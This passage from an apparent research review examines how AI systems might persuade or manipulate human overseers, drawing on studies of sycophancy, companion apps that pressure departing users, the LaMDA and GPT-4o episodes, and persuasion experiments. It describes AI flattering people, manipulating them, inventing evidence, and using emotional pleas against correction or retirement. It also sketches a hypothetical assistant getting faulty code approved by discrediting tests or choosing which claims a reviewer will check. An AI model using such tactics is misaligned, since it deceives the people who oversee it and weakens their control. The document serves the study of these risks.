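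In a separate experiment with 391 people, however, the agreeing AI scored no higher than a neutral one for practical advice and new perspectives, but much higher for making people feel valued (0.73 standard deviations). When another 500 people tried the agreeing, neutral and challenging AIs, 55 percent wanted to continue with the agreeing one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

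These results suggest that people give credit for agreement when they judge an answer's overall quality or helpfulness, but give little or none when they judge something specific, such as whether the advice was practical. No study has tested this with professional reviewers, but if it holds for them, it would be better to ask a rater whether the code handles an expired password than how good the answer is.

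Fang and colleagues found that people who used a chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers didn't control how long people used it, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. They also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and few people were dependent, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after one week.

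### When a user tries to leave

A user saying goodbye to a companion app, which people use for friendship or romance, is roughly like an overseer who wants to stop a system. The user has decided to leave, and the app's owner has a commercial reason to change that decision. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure to an average of 37 percent of the goodbyes, from 14 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

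In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When it wrote that it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded with them not to leave because "I need you!", they stayed for 42 seconds.

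People stayed because they were curious or because they were angry and wanted to object. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effect. Among 250 people who kept writing, 43 percent replied politely, even to the neediest messages, but 75 percent repeated that they were leaving. So the pressure delayed people's departure but usually didn't change their decision to leave. In another experiment, the "one more thing" line worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, which suggests that it doesn't depend on rapport. Needy and coercive messages also made people more inclined to stop using the app, but the curiosity line did not.

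Guilt may need more time to develop. In the interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said that their companions often expressed needs and that they felt responsible for looking after them. One woman's companion kept asking for reassurance that she loved it. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that simulated distress draws on people's instinct to care for others, which adds to their own need for attachment and makes leaving even harder. This is a theory, and the interviews can't show how common the reaction is among people who never wanted a companion.

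### An evaluator who took the system's side

Blake Lemoine was overseeing an AI system when sympathy for it came to dominate his judgement. He worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, and in autumn 2021 he began talking to LaMDA, the company's conversational AI, to test it for hate speech. He grew concerned after its answers turned to its rights and personhood, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). He concluded that LaMDA was a person, and said he had made that judgement as a priest, not as a scientist (Bloomberg, 2022).

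Lemoine then acted on LaMDA's behalf. He published their conversations and spoke to representatives of a committee of the US Congress about Google's conduct. He also said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had introduced it to one, as Lodewick reported in *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (2022). Google put him on paid leave in June 2022 for breaking confidentiality and rejected his claims after ethicists and engineers reviewed them. Kahn reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (2022) that other AI researchers almost unanimously thought he was wrong.

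Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA show how sycophancy can feed the belief that an AI is sentient. In a passage that the philosophers Curtis and Savulescu quote, Lemoine tells LaMDA that he assumes it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks if that is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely". A model that tends to agree with its user would give that answer whether or not it felt anything, so the answer was no evidence either way.

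According to GPA's *Google engineer placed on leave after claiming AI chatbot is sentient*, Lemoine had been at Google for seven years and was an expert in personalisation algorithms. His technical knowledge was not enough protection, but he is a single case. His colleagues reviewed the same evidence and weren't persuaded, and Google didn't change its decisions about LaMDA because of him. The harm to Google was a leak, which is a different failure from approving bad work.

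### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment to GPT-4o changed OpenAI's decision to withdraw it, at least for a while. In August 2025 the company replaced the model in ChatGPT with its successor, GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and VentureBeat reported that they valued GPT-4o's tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. OpenAI gave in within 24 hours and restored the model for paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

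On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said it had earlier brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, such as developing creative ideas, to another model. These subscribers had also preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" (quoted in TechRadar). By the time of the announcement, only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

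PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a petition to save GPT-4o had over 13,000 signatures by early February. Another petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, asked the company not to "silence the model we trust". *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the retirement an "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". OpenAI retired the model on 13 February, although developers could still use it through the programming interface.

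Some of these users were customers defending a product they had paid for and built their work around. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to save itself. It was known for a style that The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as people-pleasing, and that style was enough to win it defenders. Training overseers to resist charm would not have helped, because the people who decided on its retirement didn't need to feel any attachment themselves for their customers' attachment to threaten revenue.

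### When sympathy amounts to exploitation

Lemoine's critics assumed that his sympathy was a mistake. Leading companies now disagree about whether sympathy for an AI is always a mistake. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. He has warned that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control, TechSpot reported in December 2026. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake.

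Suleyman warns about how training a model to value its own welfare affects the model. An overseer's sympathy can also weaken control, because she may hesitate to correct or shut down a system that she thinks can suffer. The case of LaMDA suggests that this can happen even without such training.

But a system exploits an overseer's sympathy only if the sympathy is misplaced or serves a purpose she would reject. If LaMDA had been able to feel pleasure and pain, that would have mattered morally, as the Prindle Institute (2022) pointed out, and Lemoine would have been right to care. Suppose the engineer's assistant writes that rejections distress it. Her sympathy is misplaced if the assistant has no feelings, and even if it does have them and her sympathy is well founded, that gives her no reason to let faulty login code reach the bank's customers. She could keep rejecting bad code but word her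 rejections more gently.

The decision to retire a model is harder to treat in this way. If the model has interests, they bear directly on the decision, and an overseer who gives them some weight isn't being manipulated. But she can't tell from the system's manner whether it has any. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who spent a month with warm versions of the model scored 5 points higher out of 100 on belief that AI is really conscious than those who had cold versions. A single conversation had no such effect. There is no reason to think the warm versions were any more conscious than the cold ones, so people were responding to style. This supports Suleyman's worry about seemingly conscious systems more than it supports his certainty that none of them can suffer. A company that takes moral status seriously has its own reason to keep pleas out of the review process, since they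 make the question harder to answer.

### Which findings carry over to paid overseers

The effects of repeated contact probably extend to people who oversee AI systems. Kirk and colleagues recruited a representative sample of British adults, most of whom hadn't gone looking for a companion, and found that their attachment grew with five to ten minutes of contact a day. A code maintainer may work with her assistant for hours. Most overseers also work through text, and in the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who typed to the chatbot became slightly more dependent than people who spoke to it for the same length of time.

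It is less clear whether talking only about work protects people from becoming attached. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed politics relied on the AI less than those who discussed their feelings, by almost 9 points. But in Fang and colleagues' trial, heavy users became more dependent when they were given impersonal topics than when they chose their own. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that, in the same trial, even people who could talk to an ordinary assistant about anything they liked grew keener on emotional support from AI. An overseer might therefore become attached without discussing anything personal, but the evidence for this is thin.

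Participants in the flattery experiments were mostly hearing about their own conduct or opinions, so the effect of praise should carry over best where an overseer also has something of her own at stake. The engineer has less reason to want a stranger's code to be good, but she does have a stake when the assistant praises a design she chose or accepts a correction she made. Her pride in catching a mistake could then make her less careful with the rest of the change.

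Findings about lonely users don't apply well to overseers, who mostly use the system at work and among colleagues. Studies of companion users also call for caution because their subjects are self-selected. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Those who stay are presumably the people a companion suits, while employers assign overseers to a system whether they like it or not.

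Attachment as strong as Lemoine's or the GPT-4o campaigners' is therefore likely to be rare among overseers. How much that helps depends on how the organisation assigns approvals. If the bank always sends login changes to the same engineer, she probably won't become that attached. If any one of five hundred reviewers can approve a change, and the system can influence which of them sees it, a single susceptible reviewer is enough to get the change approved.

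## How persuasive are AI systems, and do social cues explain it?

An AI system can persuade an overseer who feels no attachment to it. When the engineer at the bank objects to a line of code, her assistant usually replies with reasons, and sometimes she changes her mind. Researchers have measured how much conversations like this change people's opinions and, more recently, what they do with their money. Some have also tried to find out whether the persuasion comes from what a system says or from how it treats the person.

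### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had a proven talent for persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

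The human persuaders had several advantages. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Number | Shift in opinion compared with the unrelated chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
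| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among participants who had opposed a position beforehand, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

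The coached debaters spent eight hours with the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but they were only one point more persuasive than before, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

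In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade people to give part of a small but real bonus of £1 to Save the Children. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than the comparison group, while people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, over three times the effect.

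### More claims, delivered faster

Much of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the coached debaters tied with it.

These limits cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. People's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7. People rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human, but it persuaded them less, so seeming human can't explain why the unrestricted AI was more persuasive.

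Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness. But this is a correlation between only 13 group averages, and the limits on the AI changed length, speed and number of claims together, so neither result isolates the effect of the claims.

Other researchers have come closer by removing one element at a time. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI tried to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers stopped it from using evidence or reasoned counterarguments, its effect was clearly weaker. When they let it supply relevant facts without telling it to persuade anyone, belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the full version. Halving the length of the conversation also made no clear difference, perhaps because the AI still made about 18 claims.

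Style seems to matter less than facts and evidence. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot presented the same facts in several ways, including by asking reflective questions that might lead people to persuade themselves. Every version moved views by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, contrary to what theories of persuasion had predicted. PsyPost also reports that in other experiments, conducted during elections, chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when researchers took away their facts and evidence.

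A personal approach didn't help the human persuaders in the British experiments either. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, but these were no more persuasive than the rest.

People couldn't tell the AI's good claims from its bad ones, so we can't conclude that it wins by rational persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people suspected their partner of making things up, and false claims were associated with about as much change of opinion as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the argument that convinces a particular person. People may also use the length of the list as a mental shortcut for judging the strength of the case.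 A system that padded its case to exploit that shortcut would be manipulating people, as El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation.

The explanation is also weaker for actions than for opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which conversations packed with information did less to get people to take political action. In their own donation experiment, the AI had instructions to explain what a gift would achieve, but people rated it above the canvassers on every measure, including empathy and how much it stirred their emotions. They may have rated it highly on everything simply because they felt convinced. Approving a code change is an action, so social cues could matter more there than the experiments on political opinions suggest.

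### When researchers tell an AI to manipulate

Most of the experiments above were about persuasion in general. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, looked at manipulation itself. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a question of public policy, finance or health under one of three conditions:

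- **Information cards.** They read cards that favoured one choice and had no contact with the AI.
- **Hidden goal.** They talked to the model, which had a secret instruction to steer them towards one choice. Its instructions also told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- **Hidden goal with manipulation.** The model had a secret goal and an instruction to use specific manipulative cues in pursuing it.

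Participants gave their opinion before and after. They could then act on it by committing in principle and by committing money.

The model used manipulative cues in 30.3 percent of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8 percent when given only a hidden goal. Yet people's beliefs and behavior often didn't differ between the two conditions. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses such cues ("propensity") doesn't consistently predict how well they work ("efficacy"). Participants were randomly assigned to a version of the model, so this is fairly good evidence that manipulative cues don't account for most of the persuasion. If they did, people should have changed their minds more often when the model used them over three times as often.

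The researchers also found that people tended to change their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned others or cast doubt on the person's own environment. These are correlations, because the model chose its cues during the conversation instead of having them assigned at random. It may have appealed to guilt mainly when somebody was already resisting, in which case guilt would be associated with less change even if it helped a little. Somebody who distrusts doctors may lead the model to criticize doctors, and may have been easy to persuade anyway. To test whether an appeal to fear changes minds, researchers would have to decide at random which conversations contain one and keep the facts in them the same.

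If the pattern does turn out to be causal, remarks that discredit other sources are more worrying than appeals to pity. An assistant would get more from the engineer by mentioning how often the bank's tests raise false alarms, or how the security team exaggerates, than by begging her to approve its change. Such remarks don't require her to like the assistant, because they work by reducing her trust in the sources she would use to check its work.

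A model may also be warm regardless of what it is arguing for. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers told an AI adviser to build rapport and argue for assigned answers. Its social tactics hardly changed between questions, although its arguments varied a great deal.

Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed clearly between domains and between countries, and they warn against assuming that results from one domain or country apply to another. None of the domains they studied closely resembled reviewing software or approving an AI agent's actions.

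### Why people argue less with an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a short account of research with S. Jung, reports that people argued less with a partner they thought was an AI, and that this partner persuaded them more. The participants discussed matters of taste, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. Some believed the partner was a chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, so only the belief differed.

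The reason seems to be that people see no point in arguing with an AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

This complicates the idea that AI gains influence by triggering social instincts. The urge to win the other person over is also a social instinct, and it protects people because someone looking for objections may find a good one. Tomaino's participants lost some of that protection because they did not treat the AI as a person.

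Overseers always know that they are dealing with an AI, so the finding could apply to them directly. But the engineer has seen her assistant rewrite code whenever she complained, so she has good reason to think that arguing with it works. Her job also requires her to look for objections, while the people chatting about exercise were not asked to do so.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make people harder to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in the UK in which a chatbot moved opinions by about 13 points whether or not the chat was labeled "AI-generated". Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them halved the effect, although a similar warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*.

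### Persuading people of things that are false

An overseer's main concern is whether a system can persuade her of something untrue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. Three of the four experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and belief changed as follows on a scale from 0 to 100:

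| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

When the AI was not instructed to be accurate, it was on average as persuasive arguing for a false theory as arguing against it, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against. People also rated the misleading AI as more collaborative than the honest one and thought its arguments were stronger. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the misleading AI could confirm their judgement while the honest one had to challenge it. This explanation fits the research on flattery.

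A single instruction reduced the misleading AI's effect by about two thirds. In about 15 percent of conversations, the model didn't try to argue for the theory and often argued against it instead. But when it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64 percent of the standard version's, largely because it arranged true facts to suggest something false. At the bank, an assistant could list thirty tests that its change passes, all of which a reviewer could confirm, and leave out what happens when a password expires.

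The instruction also works only if the model follows it, so it protects better against careless developers than against a system with its own aims. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points.

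People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. An experienced overseer may well both trust AI and use it often, so it isn't clear whether her experience would make her easier or harder to persuade. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would publish it. The three models that raised private belief so much had little effect on what people would say in public. A reviewer approves a change under her own name, which may make her more careful than her private opinion of the code would suggest.

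### Small effects outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, people conversed because researchers paid them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life, with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up on its own. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

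Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. Kalla concludes that the usual experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

Unlike the open chatbot, though, the covert one hid its purpose and had to wait for its subject to come up, which may not have happened often in eight weeks of conversations about things like recipes and homework. The experiment can't show how much each difference weakened its effect. Hidden steering may work better when it concerns the decision a person is making. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book with the help of a search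 engine or an AI, and hid the commercial steering from them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can persuade people to make purchases.

Changes in opinion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer measurable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to Save the Children.

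A trusted adviser doesn't always change what people do, even in the laboratory. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told those who had a discussion whether they were talking to an AI or a person. People rated the AI much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without a discussion, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

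The AI endorsed people's plans in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. People thought advisers were less manipulative the more the advisers seemed to agree with them. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how much it would give, it said the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversation it suggested about £37, almost the same as the human advisers, apparently because it adapted to the person it was advising.

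Advisers with better ratings didn't have more influence, as with the robot's bribe in New Zealand. But this is only weak evidence against AI persuasion, because nobody had told the advisers to push for a particular sum. The AI that raised money for Save the Children had a target, and people gave more.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI systems are much less persuasive in everyday life than in the laboratory. If every political campaign and intelligence agency can use a persuader better than any human, we should see the effects by now, and he finds no evidence of them. His explanation, given in the subtitle, is that "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

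Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the easy part. Getting somebody's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is modest even though AI can produce text almost for free, because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

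Others think people won't be able to stop listening. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could influence a person's allies and nearly all the information the person sees, and that the truth isn't guaranteed to win in such conditions. This is a forecast about future systems, so today's evidence can't refute it. The evidence on present use is also thin. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of extremists using AI to recruit and of state-linked groups using it to get people hired under false identities, but adds that such examples don't show how effective the influence is.

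On voters, Tadepalli and Simon have the stronger argument for now. Kalla's result matches what they predict, and it comes from an experiment rather than from a failure to notice any effects.

### An overseer has to keep listening

The conditions that make these experiments unrealistic for voters are close to normal for an overseer. Researchers paid people to follow an argument on a screen for a quarter of an hour, which is much like what the bank pays the engineer to do. She can often find out what a change does most quickly by asking the assistant that wrote it. Simon's bottleneck of attention hardly exists for her. Every exchange also concerns the decision she has to make, so Kalla's open conversation is a better guide to her position than the eight covert weeks.

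The fading of these effects doesn't help the overseer much either. A campaign needs a voter's new opinion to last until polling day, but an overseer's mistaken belief about login code only has to last until she approves it. The code then stays in use even if she later changes her mind. A correction is therefore most useful before she decides. Costello and colleagues found that correcting the AI's false claims right after the conversation more than undid the damage.

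She does have advantages that the participants lacked. They were mostly discussing policies, where no test gives the right answer, while she can run the code. She can also put off the decision until tomorrow or ask a colleague. Knowledge helps a little too. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. And she can read the assistant's notes without discussing them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation moved people 41 to 52 percent further than a 200-word written message.

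This evidence suggests that she should worry less about an assistant's charm than about whether it makes plausible claims faster than she can check them. If the bank removed every compliment from its assistant's messages, those claims would remain, and they are the most persuasive part.

Social cues could still affect how much people check before they accept an AI's work. These experiments did not measure that; they recorded what people believed, gave or said they would post. Suppose the assistant defends its 1,200-line change with 37 claims and the engineer has time to check five. Six pleasant weeks with the assistant may affect whether she takes the other 32 on trust or sends the change back.

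## Does a system persuade better when it knows the person?

If the engineer has time to check only five of her assistant's 37 claims, an assistant that could predict which five she would pick could make sure those were sound. It would be doing this through user modelling, which means inferring a person's traits, beliefs and state of mind and choosing what to say accordingly. To do it well, a system would have to learn what she is generally like, track how she is reacting, predict her response to each possible message, and pick the message most likely to get the intended response. Today's systems are much better at some of these steps than at others, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much user modelling increases their persuasiveness.

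### Working out what someone is like

Ordinary writing reveals a lot about its author. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred personal attributes from everyday text, and AI agents identified who wrote pseudonymous posts.

Personality is harder to infer from text. Psychologists usually describe it by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites studies in which models' estimates from text correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at about 0.25 to 0.40. A correlation of 0.3 means that the estimates account for only 9 percent of the variation in people's scores. In one of these studies, the model also did poorly at identifying which of its estimates were right.

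Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had GPT-4 and three open models read people's Facebook posts and fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. Reading the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate than the models' default answers or guesses based on the general population. The models often placed people with very high or low scores near the middle, although these are the people for whom a tailored message should differ most from a standard one. All four models are now old, so newer ones may do better.

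An assistant at work has less need to guess at an engineer's personality. Whenever she rejects a change and explains why, she tells it what she cares about, and after forty reviews it has a record of the kind of decisions it would need to predict.

### Following how someone feels now

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot argues better when it can track a person's bodily reactions. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In half the conversations, the headset sent their heart rate and pupil size to the model, which had instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

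Before participants learned about this, they rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Over the whole experiment, they moved towards its position in 53 percent of conversations with the signals and 26 percent of those without. But the chatbot without signals also had no instructions to adapt to the person's state, so the instructions may explain some of the difference. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, which may have made it sound more confident.

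A coding assistant can't see an engineer's pupils, but it might see how long she takes to reply, or that it is late on a Friday. Nobody has tested whether such clues would help it persuade her, and the result from 24 volunteers in headsets provides little evidence about that.

### Predicting a response and choosing a message

Researchers test how well a model can predict a person by building "digital twins", models that receive information about one person and then answer questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins built from interviews and surveys. They reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 86 percent as well as those people did when they retook it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins with only demographic facts scored 74 percent on this measure, so the extra detail helped moderately with opinions.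 It also reports that twins with fuller information scored 66 percent on economic games, so they were worse at predicting choices than opinions.

A system can choose more persuasive replies by predicting how each one will change a person's view, and it can do this without a profile of the person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale for open models and 0.6 points for commercial ones. The basic version of the predictor used only the conversation so far.

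A system has a harder task when it must ask for the information it needs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game. "Theory of mind" means understanding others through their beliefs and desires. In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals' effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Revealing two particular facts would win the target over, but revealing everything would lead it to choose a different proposal. The persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants before deciding what to hold back.

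In the first experiment, the target was a program that responded only to facts, answered questions honestly and volunteered nothing. When the researchers told the persuader what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's o3 model succeeded in 65 percent of games and human persuaders in 22 percent. When the persuader had to find this out, o3 succeeded in 6 percent and humans in 29 percent. The model asked fewer questions than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

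But when people played the target, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even when it had to find out what the target knew (51 percent for o3, 34 percent for humans). Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric and other means that don't depend on understanding them. o3 dates from April 2025, and later models may be better at asking people what they know. A system may also not need to ask its overseer, because it can learn about her from her review comments and her employer's published standards. Its position would then be closer to the version of the game in which o3 did best.

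### Why the experiments on tailoring disagree

Three well-known sets of experiments appear to conflict on whether a message is more persuasive when an AI tailors it to the person: *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024); *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025); and *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

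| Experiments | People | What the AI knew | What the tailored version competed with | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | 1,788 | Mostly one personality trait, moral value or political leaning | Mostly messages written for a different type of person | How effective a message seemed; what people said they would pay |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation | A human opponent, or GPT-4 without these facts | Agreement before and after a debate |
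| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 76,977 | The person's opinion and reasons for it, sometimes with demographic facts | An AI without this information | Opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 |

Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for particular kinds of people, such as a phone advert for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Matching the message to the person had a significant benefit in 20 of 33 tests. In their last study, people offered $117 more for a weekend in Rome after an advert tailored to their most pronounced trait than after a generic one, but tailoring made no reliable difference for a pair of sneakers.

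In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, people who debated a GPT-4 that knew the six facts about them had 81 percent higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human. The paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that second claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate is 49 percent higher odds with the facts than without them, but the interval runs from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher. The experiment shows that GPT-4 with the facts persuaded better than people did, but it can't establish that the facts were the reason.

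*Levers* found that tailoring to the person had a real but very small benefit, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than one point with any of the three methods tested. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

Much of the disagreement can be explained by what each study compared tailored messages with. Most of the studies by Matz and colleagues compared them with messages meant for somebody else, and a mismatched message may persuade less well than a generic one. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic appeals in both studies, while correctly tailored ones beat generic appeals in only one. The headline result from Salvi and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring either, because it also includes any general advantage GPT-4 had over a human debater.

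The result also depends on what is measured, since people can find an advert more appealing without being willing to pay more. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of a message, people still rated the matched versions higher, but the effect on what they would pay was no longer significant.

Supporters of tailoring reasonably reply that demographic facts are a poor guide to what persuades a person. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) accept that their earlier study, which used one model and demographic facts and found no benefit, may set only a lower limit on what tailoring can do. *Levers* partly answers this point, since its models had people's own reasons for their opinions and still persuaded only slightly better.

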